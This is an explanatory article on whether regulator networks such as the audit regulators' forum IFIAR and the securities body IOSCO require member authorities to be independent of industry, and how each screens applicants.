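# Independence from industry as a condition of membership in regulator networks

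## What does it mean to make independence a condition of membership?

A regulator network is a standing body through which national authorities in one field share information and methods, usually without treaty powers. Bank supervisors, insurance regulators, competition authorities and medicines inspectors all have one. Most attendees are officials who inspect firms or bring cases at home, and foreign ministries play little part. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies economic policy, describes these networks as loose ties between peers that grow out of frequent contact instead of formal negotiation. *The contribution of trans-governmental networks of regulators to international regulatory co-operation*, an OECD study, covers 144 of them.

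A network may admit every authority that does the relevant work, or it may set membership conditions that an authority must meet to join or stay in. One possible condition is independence from industry, meaning freedom from control or undue influence by the firms or profession that the authority oversees. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) has such a condition. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) instead checks the legal powers of authorities that want to sign its information-sharing agreement. People often confuse these two requirements.

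The question has arisen for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI systems, and these institutes have formed an international network. Another reason is that outside testers need ever more access to developers' models, as the defence think tank RUSI argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Researchers have also raised the concern that AI companies may shape public policy to serve their own interests, including Wei, Ezell and colleagues in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*.

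### What members gain

The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter sorts networks by purpose in *A New World Order* (2004). Some exist to exchange information, some to help members enforce their laws across borders, and some to bring national rules closer together, though most do a little of each.

The clearest benefit is information. Few authorities can afford all the expertise they need, and the OECD points out in *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* that regulators who co-operate can pool evidence, compare policy choices and learn from countries with a longer track record. There are few figures for the value of such co-operation, and one of them comes from a formal OECD arrangement rather than a regulator network. Countries in that arrangement accept one another's chemical safety data and together save more than €309 million a year.

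Membership also brings recognition, which Slaughter treats as a source of status that officials seek. Slaughter gives the example of a group of finance ministers that began as the G-22, grew to 33 countries because governments insisted on seats, and later shrank to the G-20. A new authority with doubters at home can benefit a good deal from a place among established foreign peers.

Members also gain influence over common standards. IFIAR, for example, sends comments to the bodies that write international auditing standards, and its members shape those comments. Members do not share this influence equally. Slaughter draws on a study by the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, which found that rules and practices tend to spread through networks from stronger regulators to weaker ones. One securities regulator told Raustiala that a main result of American networking was the spread of the "regulatory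 gospel" of US securities law.

### Capture, and why other members care about it

An authority is captured when it serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition, under which regulation must repeatedly move away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. A rule that benefits firms does not by itself meet this definition, because firms can also profit from a regulator's mistakes or from a good rule.

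Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and policy. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If so, a network that excluded every authority with even weak capture would have few members.

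Proving capture is hard. Carpenter and Moss expect anyone who alleges it to give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, evidence that policy shifted away from that interest toward the industry's, and evidence that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases. A panel of foreign officials reading an application could rarely meet it. An independence condition instead tests whether firms have the means to steer the authority, which is easier to see. An authority may therefore fail the test while serving the public faithfully, or pass without doing so.

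One reason regulators care whether firms have captured their counterparts abroad is that authorities working together on enforcement may share unpublished evidence about companies. Signatories to IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Co-operation* must be able to protect such material, according to the guide to the agreement, but a legal duty of confidence is less reassuring when the recipient takes direction from the company under investigation.

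Regulators also rely on each other's findings, and audit regulation has the clearest example. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies on US public markets, wherever those auditors are based. By December 2007 more than 800 foreign firms from 86 countries had registered with it. Inspecting them all unaided would be slow and would cause friction with foreign governments, so the board may rely on the home regulator's work. The PCAOB's *Request for Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement* (2007) describes a sliding scale in which the board relies more on home systems that are more independent and rigorous. At the top of the scale, which the document calls full reliance, the foreign authority would plan the inspection, do the fieldwork and make the findings. If the audit firms controlled that authority, US investors would in effect be trusting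 the firms to inspect themselves. Under the PCAOB's *Section 6. International*, the board may also weigh a foreign system's independence and rigour when it decides how far to assist that system's inspections and investigations.

The last reason is reputation. Slaughter calls networks "bearers of reputation" because members learn how their peers behave and have reason to care what those peers think. She cites the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who argues that outsiders trust a member more when they know it has a standing in the network to protect. If a network keeps captured authorities as members, outsiders have less reason to trust the others.

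However, a strict condition withholds training and contacts from officials at such authorities, unless the network offers them some lesser status in the meantime. Slaughter observes that officials in countries with corrupt or ineffective governments are often the ones who most need support if enforcement across borders is to work.

### Four things a condition can test

A membership condition can concern the kind of body that applies, its legal powers, its independence or its performance.

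Reviewers can most easily establish what kind of body the applicant is, usually from the law that created it. IFIAR wants members that regulate audits in the public interest, which excludes trade associations and university departments, however well informed.

It takes more reading to check whether an authority has the legal power to demand documents, question witnesses, punish a firm, and pass what it learns to a foreign counterpart. The evidence for this is also mostly in statutes, and a reviewer who knows the legal system can compare the applicant's answers with the text.

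The PCAOB's Rule 4012, in *Section 4. Inspections*, is a detailed test of independence and performance. It governs one regulator's reliance on others and is not a membership condition, but a network could borrow most of it. The board may consider whether the government alone appoints and removes the people who run the foreign system, without approval from or consultation with anyone connected with an audit firm. It may consider whether most of the decision-makers hold no accounting licence and held none in the five years before they took office, and whether most of them, including the chief executive, are not practising accountants. It may also ask whether the firms can change or influence the system's funding. On performance, the board looks for a record of disciplinary cases and suitable penalties, but only where the system has existed for a reasonable time. That condition matters for networks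 because a new authority has no record to examine.

An authority can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, it may have full legal powers but be governed by practising auditors, or it may be independent but have no right to see a firm's files. Under Rule 4012, the board therefore considers both whether the foreign system has the powers to inspect, investigate and punish, and whether it can use each power without the approval of anyone tied to the profession.

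People who agree on the principle can still disagree about how much independence is enough. The 2007 proposal would have allowed full reliance on a foreign authority even if only a majority of its governing body were independent of the auditing profession. A PCAOB board member objected in the *Statement on Consideration of Proposing Release of Full Reliance Policy Statement*: "That is not independence." The argument for a majority rule is that people who have practised in a technical field tend to be the ones with expertise in it, but a minority of insiders may therefore know far more than the colleagues who outvote them.

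### Independence from whom, and on paper or in practice

Much of the academic literature on independent regulators is about independence from politicians rather than from firms. Political independence means that ministers and other parts of government do not direct a regulator's particular decisions. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* defines it as the degree to which an agency makes its day-to-day decisions without interference from politicians or regard for their preferences, and notes that agencies can also be independent of other actors, including the industries they regulate.

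Independence from politicians and independence from industry can conflict. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes an index of independence from politicians that considers whether a single minister or a wider group appoints the agency's head, and whether the budget comes from government or from other sources, such as fees on the regulated firms. Appointment by one minister and a budget from the treasury indicate political dependence. Yet the PCAOB's rule favours appointment by government alone, and IFIAR's *Core Principles*, which regulators need not meet to be members, call for funding free from the influence of auditors and audit firms. Industry fees are compatible with that principle if the law fixes them and the firms cannot withhold them, but firms that negotiate the amount each year gain influence over the authority.

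Suppose a country puts its audit authority inside the finance ministry. The minister appoints the authority's head, can dismiss them at any time and can stop any inspection. The treasury provides all the authority's funding, and the law bars anyone with a tie to an audit firm from working there. It would be independent from industry, at least in law, but would have no political independence.

Suppose the head of an audit authority hopes to become a partner at the country's largest audit firm and quietly drops any finding the firm dislikes. The authority still has formal independence from industry, because the law still sets rules on its appointments, funding and conflicts of interest. But it has lost its actual independence, which shows in how an authority decides and behaves.

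Gilardi and Maggetti present scores for the formal and actual, or "de facto", independence of 16 European regulators of finance, telecoms and competition. Formal independence accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in de facto independence. The estimated slope was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, so the data are compatible with no relationship. The German financial regulator and the Swedish competition authority were scored as more independent in practice than on paper, while the Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency were scored as less independent in practice. Sixteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate link, and these scores measure distance from politicians. Gilardi and Maggetti nevertheless conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for de facto independence, including independence from regulated industries.

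Formal independence is much easier to check than actual independence, which is a problem for any network that wants to set a condition. To judge actual independence from firms, Gilardi and Maggetti look at how often people move between the agency and the industry, how often the two sides are in contact, whether the agency's budget and organisation are adequate, and what other professional work its board members do. A foreign panel can read a statute in a week, but to learn any of those things it would need the applicant's full co-operation and probably a visit.

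### When the check happens, and who may be in the room

A network can check a condition once, when an authority applies, or check it again later. Slaughter recommends clear criteria for "initial and continuing membership" but expects the entry criteria to achieve more. Officials from different countries dislike censuring one another, partly out of courtesy and partly for fear of being censured themselves, and she finds it hard to picture regulators "blithely expelling" a member even for corruption. An authority that wants to join has a reason to change, and its government has a reason to help. Slaughter suggests a period of candidate membership during which existing members train and monitor the applicant, with suspension available later for severe breaches. She was proposing what networks could do, and she acknowledged that nobody could yet support such claims of impact systematically.

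A single check is not enough because authorities change. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission, because the older such a commission got, the more it would adopt the railroads' views. Carpenter and Moss caution that writers have long quoted Olney's letter as proof of capture when it is only a prediction by an interested party. The prediction is still plausible, and a network that never rechecks its members cannot find out whether it has come true of one of them. The PCAOB can respond to change more easily because it decides how far to rely on a foreign system before each inspection, and so can reduce its reliance gradually. A network that offers only full membership must choose between doing nothing and expelling a member.

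Conditions on members are also separate from rules about whether companies can take part in the network's meetings. IFIAR requires its members to be independent of the audit profession, but it runs a working group that engages with the six largest global audit networks. The OECD describes the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose founding members are all regulators, as a partnership between regulatory authorities and regulated industry. A network could instead bar companies from every meeting but admit authorities that those companies control, and the companies could then learn from those members what happened.

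## How does the audit regulators' forum keep the audit profession out?

Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors, and for most of the twentieth century accountants policed that work themselves. In the United States, the large audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls under a scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's body. Self-regulation lost most of its defenders after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid much of its debt. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Exactly two of the board's five members must be current or former certified accountants, and none may work for an audit firm while in office. Listed companies,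 not their auditors, pay the fees that provide most of the board's money.

Other countries set up their own audit regulators over the next few years, and regulators from 18 of them founded IFIAR in Paris on 15 September 2006. According to the Irish regulator IAASA's announcement, *International audit regulators establish an International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR)* (2006), the founders wanted to share knowledge of audit markets and inspections, work together, and give other international bodies a point of contact. The PCAOB attended only as an observer, but one of its officials was chairing IFIAR by 2013.

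The founders called themselves independent regulators from the start but had no written test of independence. Members did not ratify a charter until 2008, according to the timeline in IFIAR's *Cooperation in International Audit Regulation*. Membership reached 50 in 2014 and 55 in 2019, and is now 57, including regulators from territories such as Gibraltar and the Cayman Islands. Recent entrants include the regulators of India and of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone. Representatives of 50 jurisdictions attended the twentieth-anniversary meeting in Paris in April 2026 (IFIAR, 2026).

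### The charter's two conditions

IFIAR's *Charter* (2013) set two conditions for membership. A regulator had to be independent of the audit profession, including audit firms, professional bodies and any organisation associated with the profession. It also had to regulate audits in the public interest and, in particular, have ultimate responsibility for recurring inspections of the firms that audit public interest entities (usually listed companies, banks and insurers).

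The charter gave two indicators of independence. First, most members of the regulator's governing body should be non-practitioners, meaning people who do not work as auditors, with an "appropriate cooling off period" for former auditors. Second, the regulator's funding should be free of undue influence by the profession.

The charter presented its indicators as examples, so a regulator that missed one did not automatically fail. Reviewers could also consider other evidence, such as who appoints the board. This flexibility helps a network whose members have very different legal systems, but it makes the result harder for applicants to predict and for outsiders to check.

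The indicators are also imprecise. The charter did not specify the length of the cooling-off period, whereas the criterion in the PCAOB's Rule 4012 is five years without an accounting licence. It also did not define the "relevant" governing body. Several members are large financial regulators, and audit regulation is a small part of their work, so a reviewer could assess either the commission that runs the whole organisation or the committee that decides audit cases.

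Regulators could meet the inspection condition "either directly or through independent oversight". A regulator could therefore leave the inspection visits to a professional body if it supervised the work and kept ultimate responsibility for it. This can spare a small country from hiring its own inspectors. However, it also means that accountants' organisations may do much of the daily work within a member's system, and the regulator has to notice when they have been too lenient.

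The condition was not meant to exclude everyone with a background in auditing. Kevin Prendergast, IFIAR's current chair and the head of the Irish regulator, once worked in an audit firm and is a fellow of Chartered Accountants Ireland. He has also spent about two decades in enforcement and regulation. A rule against former auditors would leave many authorities short of competent staff.

The charter did allow the audit profession to attend meetings by invitation. IFIAR's permanent observers are public or international bodies, such as the World Bank and the Basel Committee of bank supervisors, but the officers could invite any other organisation to all or part of a particular meeting. IFIAR has met the leaders of the six largest audit networks since 2008. Under the charter, invited guests have no vote, and the chair can close parts of a meeting when members want to discuss confidential matters.

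### What has changed since 2013

The present charter, which took effect on 25 April 2022, still requires independence from the profession. IFIAR's summary of the charter states this requirement in a single line without listing indicators, so it doesn't show whether the 2013 indicators above still apply.

IFIAR has slightly broadened its inspection condition since 2013. In its current guidance to applicants, it wants a member to be responsible for both inspections and the regulatory measures that follow from them. An authority that inspects firms but must leave any action on the results to a professional body would find this harder to satisfy than the 2013 wording.

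The meaning of "Associate" has changed much more. In 2013 an Associate was a regulator that met every membership requirement but might not be able to pay the full annual fee. It could attend plenary meetings and workshops for up to two years, but it could not vote or join the working groups. Today an Associate is an independent regulator that has legal authority over auditors but has not yet started recurring inspections or exercised its responsibility for them. IFIAR (2022) presented the new category as a way for early-stage regulators to benefit from contact with the network.

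The category now resembles the candidate membership that Slaughter proposed, except that an applicant must be independent before it can become an Associate, even though it need not have inspected anyone yet. A country whose accountants still regulate themselves therefore gets no formal status. It can still get advice, because IFIAR works with governments interested in independent oversight and published a guide for them in 2016. It is hard to tell how much regulators use the new category, since IFIAR's *Member Directory* lists members and observers but no Associates.

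In 2013 an Advisory Council of up to seven member authorities assisted IFIAR's chair and vice-chair. Since April 2017 IFIAR has had a Board, on which regulators from 16 jurisdictions now sit.

### From application to vote

Under the 2013 procedure, the chair and vice-chair, both officials of member authorities elected for two years, reviewed each application. They consulted the Advisory Council, whose role in this has presumably passed to the Board. If the officers and the Council agreed that the applicant met the criteria, and they had no other concerns, the officers could recommend approval. They then asked the members to vote, either at the next plenary meeting or in writing.

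IFIAR tried to decide by consensus, which its charter defined as a finding by the officers that members unanimously supported a proposal or that none objected to it. One objection prevented consensus, but if reasonable efforts to reach agreement failed, the members could still admit an applicant with at least 90 percent of the votes. At least two-thirds of the members had to be present, or to take part if the vote was in writing.

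With today's 57 members, these rules would give a small minority a veto. If everyone voted, the applicant would need 52 votes, so six opponents could keep it out. At the minimum turnout of 38, it would need 35 votes, so four opponents would be enough. The same threshold applied to the budget and to new working groups, but members elected their chair by a simple majority. A threshold this high makes it hard for two lenient officers to bring in a doubtful applicant. But it also lets a few members exclude an independent regulator because of a diplomatic quarrel, since the charter did not require opponents to give reasons.

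The charter did not list the documents an applicant had to send, and it did not provide for a visit. Reviewers can use legal texts to judge most of what the indicators cover. With the founding statute and a list of board members, they can count the non-practitioners, look for a rule on former auditors and see where the funding comes from.

Reviewers learn much less about conduct that shows whether a regulator is actually independent, such as whether senior staff soften a finding after a firm calls them. For example, the PCAOB would do well on every indicator, yet some of its staff leaked confidential inspection plans to the audit firm KPMG. Reviewers could ask other members what they knew about an applicant, but the charter did not require them to.

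Outsiders see even less of the process, because the charter required IFIAR to publish its list of members but not its assessments of applicants or its reasons for admitting them. Authorities can therefore describe their admission as they like. When Malaysia's Audit Oversight Board joined in September 2010, the country's Securities Commission called this recognition of a "well-structured, independent audit regulator on par with agencies from other jurisdictions", according to The Star's *AOB accepted into International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators* (2010). Membership is reasonable evidence that the Malaysian board was independent of the profession on paper, but weak evidence that it was on a par with its peers, because IFIAR sets a minimum standard and does not rank its members.

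### Higher standards that members need not meet

IFIAR's *Core Principles for Independent Audit Regulators* describe a good audit regulator in eleven principles. They date from 2011, and members approved a revised version in April 2022. The earlier version goes beyond the 2013 charter in several ways.

The principles call for a regulator to be free from "external political interference" as well as from commercial interests. They also cover staff. The charter's indicators cover the governing body and the funding, but the people who read audit files and write up findings are usually employees. Under the principles, these inspectors should not be practising auditors or have any affiliation with an audit firm, and no professional body should control the arrangements that keep them independent. But the same principle calls for inspectors with professional training and relevant auditing experience,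 so regulators have to recruit from the profession and then separate their recruits from it.

Under the principles, board members and staff should also be barred from having conflicts of interest, and regulators should be able to fine firms and revoke their licences. Regulators should also publish annual work plans and inspection results, either firm by firm or in total. An authority with a suitable board and funding could meet the two indicators even if it lacked most of these features.

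However, IFIAR only encourages members to work towards the principles, and in 2022 it described the revised version as an "aspirational guide". One reason is that a regulator may need a new law to comply, which only its government or parliament can provide. Insisting on full compliance would punish authorities for decisions they do not control. But a regulator usually cannot change the composition of its own board either, so the same objection could be made to the independence condition. In effect, IFIAR's members have chosen to insist on one demand that requires legislation and leave the others voluntary.

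IFIAR can admit a government ministry as long as the audit profession does not control it. Its directory lists Indonesia's Ministry of Finance as a member, and the Lithuanian member is an authority under that country's finance ministry. Neither case proves that ministers interfere in particular inspections, but a network that required formal independence from government would at least have had to examine both closely.

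There is a good case for this choice. Ministries are often the first public bodies able to take over from self-regulating accountants, and a stricter rule would have excluded them just as they were doing what IFIAR wanted. The weakness is that firms can also influence a regulator through its minister. If the head of a large audit firm persuades the finance minister to stop an inspection, the profession has influenced the regulator even though no auditor sits on its board and no firm has influenced its budget. A test that covers only direct ties between firms and the authority will miss this.

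### The separate agreement on confidential information

The agenda of the founding meeting included information sharing, but members took almost nine years to adopt a common agreement on it. IFIAR's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Co-operation in the Exchange of Information* (2015) covers non-public material from inspections, investigations, enforcement and auditor registration. The agreement creates no legal obligations, and a regulator can refuse a request that would require it to break domestic law.

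A member regulator can apply to sign the agreement but is not entitled to sign it. The applicant submits a completed questionnaire with copies of the relevant laws, codes of ethics and other rules, all in English. A group of officials from other members then assesses whether the applicant can comply with the agreement, in particular whether it can exchange information and keep what it receives confidential. The group may ask the applicant or other members for more information, and no member may take part in reviewing its own application. If the group cannot support an application, it must explain why in writing and name the provisions that are causing the problem. The applicant can then ask for a discussion before the recommendation goes to the officers.

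Existing signatories have 15 days to object to a recommendation. If nobody objects to a positive recommendation, the officers invite the applicant to sign. If the officers cannot settle an objection, the applicant can ask the signatories to decide, and at least 90 percent of them must consent. With 22 signatories that means 20, so three can block an application by voting against it or by not replying. An applicant that fails may try again once it has addressed the reasons it was turned down.

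This procedure is much more detailed than the membership procedure in the 2013 charter, and it continues after a regulator has signed. Signatories must report relevant changes in their laws and governance, and the assessment group can reopen a case if another signatory raises a concern. But the group mainly examines confidentiality and the legal ability to share information. It does not retest independence from the profession, which is checked only in the less detailed membership review.

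The agreement also shows that IFIAR expects some practising auditors to work within its member regulators, so the membership test does not exclude everyone with a stake in an audit firm. The agreement sets rules for people who work for audit firms, have a role in a regulator's governance or staff, and may see information from abroad. They must be under a duty of confidentiality. If they may have a conflict of interest, the regulator can keep them out of the matter, give them only anonymised information or use another suitable procedure. A regulator may also refuse to send information that would reach current practitioners, and the recipient needs consent or a separate agreement before passing anything on to a professional body.

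Fewer than half of IFIAR's members have signed the agreement. IFIAR lists 22 signatories, of which 21 signed on 4 April 2017 and the other, Norway, signed in June 2019.

IFIAR does not explain why the number is so low, but the text of the agreement suggests some reasons. Many members already had agreements with individual counterparts, and those take precedence over the common one. A regulator that deals mainly with two or three foreign authorities may see little need for another assessment. European law also limits the agreement. Nine of the signatories are European parties, a count that still includes the United Kingdom and Gibraltar. For them, the agreement applies to a regulator outside the European Union and its close partners only while the European Commission considers that regulator adequate. The low number is therefore not good evidence that members failed the assessment or distrust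 one another.

### An invented case: a board with nine seats

A hypothetical audit authority has a board of nine. Four members are practising auditors, and the other five are a judge, an investor, an academic, a civil servant and a retired audit partner. A levy on audit firms pays all the authority's costs, and the authority inspects every firm that audits a listed company.

Five of the nine board members are non-practitioners, so the board seems to meet the charter's first indicator. But one of the five is a retired partner. If she left her firm ten years ago, few reviewers would object. If she left last year, they have to decide whether one year is an appropriate cooling-off period, and under the 2013 charter they could defend either answer. If they decide it is not, she counts with the auditors, non-practitioners hold only four seats, and the board misses the indicator. Under the PCAOB's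 five-year standard, she would count against the authority.

Even if everyone accepts her, the number of seats does not determine who controls decisions. If the board can meet with seven members present and two of the non-practitioners are ill, the four auditors can outvote the remaining three. The auditors can also block every fine if a fine needs six of the nine votes, because the board has only five other members. A careful reviewer would ask for the voting rules as well as the list of members, and would find out whether a smaller committee decides cases before they reach the board.

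The levy does not in itself disqualify an authority. If the law sets it at 1 percent of audit fees and the tax office collects it, the firms have little influence over the authority's income. But the authority should fail on this indicator if the firms' professional association approves its budget each year, because that gives the firms a great deal of influence. Many real arrangements would fall in between. For example, the finance ministry might set the levy each year after consulting the firms, and one firm might pay 40 percent of it. Reviewers would have to judge whether the firms were negotiating the levy or only giving their views, and would probably need to see how it had changed after the firms complained.

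This authority meets both of the 2013 indicators, because its partner retired long ago and its levy is fixed by law. It also appears to meet the inspection condition, as long as it has final responsibility. It could then become a member even if its inspectors were on loan from audit firms, because the rule against such loans is in the Core Principles, not among the charter's indicators. The officers could still hesitate, since the indicators are only examples, and a handful of members could vote against it.

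The four auditors would matter again if the authority wanted to see confidential files from abroad, because it would have to show that it could keep them out of cases involving their own firms. Another regulator could still refuse a particular request if it thought the file would reach those auditors.

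## What does IOSCO test when it screens signatories?

IOSCO tests whether a securities regulator that wants to sign its multilateral memorandum of understanding (MMoU) has the legal power to obtain information about trading and pass it to regulators in other countries. It does not test whether the regulator is independent of the brokers, fund managers and exchanges it oversees. Signatories agree to help one another investigate offences such as insider dealing. Under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), reviewers check only whether an applicant's answers "accurately reflect the legal authority" of the applicant to comply with the MMoU.

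If someone buys shares in a company the day before a takeover bid, using a broker in a second country and a shell company in a third, the regulator investigating the purchase cannot force the foreign broker to hand over its records or find out on its own who owns the shell company. It has to ask the regulators in those countries, and they can help only if their own laws let them. The MMoU creates no legal obligations and does not override domestic law, so a signature from an authority without the necessary powers would be of little use to other regulators.

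Before the MMoU, some regulators relied on a web of two-party agreements, which proved cumbersome, according to an IOSCO statement carried by the exchange news service Mondo Visione (2022). The MMoU dates from May 2002 and had 129 signatories twenty years later.

### The nine questions

Applicants fill in a questionnaire with nine questions. For each one, they must identify and explain the relevant provisions of their law and attach copies.

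Under Question 1, the applicant, or another government body in its country, must be able to obtain enough records to reconstruct any trade, including the movement of money through bank and brokerage accounts. The records must also show the client, amount, time, price and broker for each trade. The applicant must also be able to find out who owns or controls companies registered in its country. In its guide for applicants, IOSCO advises them to explain whether they can get these records from people they do not regulate, such as unlicensed brokers, and how they can punish a refusal.

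Question 2 is about taking statements from witnesses. To meet the standard, an authority needs only the power to take statements from people who agree to give them.

Questions 3 and 4 deal with passing this material to foreign authorities. Under question 3, the applicant shows that it can share each kind of information, including what is already in its files. Question 4 covers the subjects on which the applicant can help: market abuse, the issue and sale of securities, the conduct of brokers and funds, and the running of exchanges and clearing houses.

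Question 5, on "independent interest", asks whether the applicant can help a foreign regulator when the applicant has no interest of its own in the case. Despite its name, it does not test independence from industry. Suppose one country bans brokers from trading ahead of their clients' large orders and a second country does not. The first country's regulator asks the second country's regulator for a broker's records. If the second regulator can use its powers only when it suspects a breach of its own country's law, it cannot help and should fail question 5.

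Question 6 covers how long firms must keep the records described in question 1, and IOSCO regards five years as the norm. Question 7 requires the applicant to disclose any secrecy laws, such as bank secrecy, that could stop it from collecting or sharing information. Question 8 covers legal limits on how foreign regulators may use shared information, such as a ban on using it in criminal cases.

Question 9, on confidentiality, comes closest to independence. The applicant has to show that it can keep foreign requests and foreign information secret. IOSCO asks for the rules that bind the applicant's staff and board members, the penalties for breaking them, and any internal code of conduct. The applicant has to show that these people may not disclose the information, but it does not have to show that none of them works for a broker.

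An authority can meet several of these requirements through another public body. If only the police can compel testimony, for instance, the securities regulator usually needs a written commitment from them on when they will help and how they will protect the information.

IOSCO expects signatories to be willing as well as able to help, but its reviewers verify only the ability. A government securities commission with the right statutory powers could answer all nine questions satisfactorily even if four of its five board members were serving stockbrokers and the stock exchange approved its budget every year. If a foreign regulator later asked about a board member's firm, the commission might stall. It could also refuse on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", which the MMoU allows as long as the commission gives its reasons.

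### From questionnaire to decision

The head of the authority signs the application and sends it to IOSCO's Secretary General in English, French, Spanish or Portuguese. The Secretary General checks that it is complete, which means every question has an answer, every answer cites specific provisions, and the applicant has enclosed the texts of those provisions.

One of seven verification teams then takes over. The teams consist of officials from member authorities who are experienced in enforcement and cross-border information sharing. They are not experts in the applicant's law, so they phone or write with questions, sometimes more than once, and this can take several months. The applicant can correct or dispute the team's draft report. If the team does not accept a comment, it forwards the comment with its recommendation.

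The report goes to the screening group, whose members come from authorities that have already signed the MMoU. The group meets three times a year. Before it recommends a rejection, it must tell the applicant in writing which MMoU provisions the applicant lacks the legal authority to meet, and give the applicant a hearing on request.

The chairs of IOSCO's Board, its Growth and Emerging Markets Committee, and the Monitoring Group make the decision. All signatories belong to the Monitoring Group. The three chairs consult the chair of the committee for the applicant's region. Before refusing an applicant, they too must name the powers it lacks and offer a hearing. A rejected applicant can ask the Board to review the case, and the Board can confirm or replace the decision.

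Unlike IFIAR's members under the 2013 charter, MMoU signatories do not vote on new applicants. The three chairs must base any refusal on a specific gap in the law. The Board's review gives applicants less protection, because the chairs act under the Board's authority and one of them leads the Board.

IOSCO also has rules on conflicts of interest among reviewers. Each verification team includes authorities from different regions and from both developed and emerging markets, with a mix of languages and legal expertise. If a team member has a conflict with the applicant, the application moves to the next available team. Members of the screening group and the three chairs stay out of the discussion and the decision if they have a potential conflict. IOSCO's guide does not define a conflict of interest, and it contains no conflict rule for the Board's review.

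### The two lists

Appendix A of the MMoU lists the signatories. An authority can send and receive requests for help as soon as it is on that list.

A member that lacks one of the powers can commit to seeking it. It answers the same questionnaire, goes through the same review and sends a letter of commitment, and IOSCO adds it to a list attached to Appendix B. IOSCO publishes the name only if the member agrees. The member may choose how its law should change, and once the change is in force it can apply again with updated answers. The MMoU itself sets no deadline for this.

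Members on the second list cannot request information under the MMoU, but they learn exactly which of their laws fall short. This helps a regulator that has to persuade a finance ministry to sponsor a bill. IOSCO suggests that foreign authorities may also be more willing to help a regulator that has shown it wants to co-operate. IFIAR requires even its Associates to be independent, whereas IOSCO puts members that have failed its test on the second list.

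IOSCO posts signatories' answers on the members-only part of its website, and signatories are supposed to keep them up to date. A regulator whose request is refused can therefore look up what the other authority said about its powers when it applied. Signatories can also raise concerns about one another, and as a last resort the three chairs can end an authority's participation.

### How signing became a condition of full membership

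IOSCO has three classes of member: ordinary, associate and affiliate. Only ordinary members vote in the Presidents Committee, the assembly that approves resolutions and amends the by-laws. Under an earlier version of the by-laws, IOSCO opened ordinary membership to any securities commission or similar governmental body, with no mention of the MMoU.

In April 2005 IOSCO resolved that new applicants for ordinary membership had to sign the MMoU, as did applicants for associate membership with primary responsibility for securities regulation in their jurisdictions. It later wrote the condition for ordinary members into its by-laws and relaxed the rule for associates, so a national regulator that has not signed can still become an associate member and attend and speak at the Presidents Committee (IOSCO 2013). Ordinary members that had not signed by 18 September 2013 kept their status.

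IOSCO lets outside authorities apply to become ordinary members and to sign at the same time, because an authority must have signed to become an ordinary member but must be a member to sign. Applicants go through the screening first and sign once IOSCO has admitted them.

The condition made the screening part of IOSCO's admission process, which probably explains some of the confusion with IFIAR's test.

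### The enhanced agreement of 2017

In 2010 IOSCO asked the screening group to develop a standard that went beyond the MMoU. The Presidents Committee endorsed the text in May 2016, and its *Resolution on the Implementation of the Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2017) settled how authorities would sign it.

The enhanced agreement adds five main powers. A signatory must be able to obtain auditors' working papers, compel witnesses to attend interviews, help with freezing assets, obtain subscriber records from internet companies, and obtain them from telephone companies. Some of these powers are limited. IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* explains in its answers to common questions that a witness who attends does not have to talk. An authority that cannot freeze assets for a foreign regulator need only explain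 how someone could get them frozen under local law. The agreement does not require any authority to intercept calls.

Authorities can sign at one of two levels. Those on list A.1 have all the new powers, while those on list A.2 lack the ones concerning telephone and internet records. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Notice of IOSCO Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2018) announced that the commission had signed at the A.1 level, subject to approval by the province's finance minister. If a signatory on A.1 loses some of its powers, the three chairs can move it to A.2 instead of removing it.

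IOSCO does not require members to sign the enhanced agreement, although it hopes that all MMoU signatories eventually will. The enhanced agreement has no equivalent of the Appendix B list for authorities that intend to sign later. Screening is again limited to legal authority, so the higher standard requires more powers but still does not test independence.

### Where IOSCO does address independence

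IOSCO has 38 principles of securities regulation, and Principle 2 states that a regulator should be "operationally independent and accountable". Under IOSCO's assessment method, this means freedom from both political and commercial interference, so the principle is broader than IFIAR's membership condition. IOSCO defines interference as formal or informal contact that affects day-to-day decisions and escapes review or scrutiny. A regulator can be part of the government and still comply. Assessors also consider whether its funding is stable, whether its head is protected from arbitrary dismissal, and whether the law protects staff who act in good faith. A separate principle covers staff conduct, including conflicts of interest.

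Outsiders carry out some of the assessments. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use the principles when they review a country's financial system, according to the Financial Stability Board's page on the standard (FSB, 2017). IOSCO's *Benchmark Worksheet* bases grades such as "fully implemented" and "broadly implemented" on the answers to a set of key questions. But graded assessments are voluntary, according to the IMF's *Use of Supervisory Standards* (2017), and the alternative is a narrower, ungraded review of selected topics.

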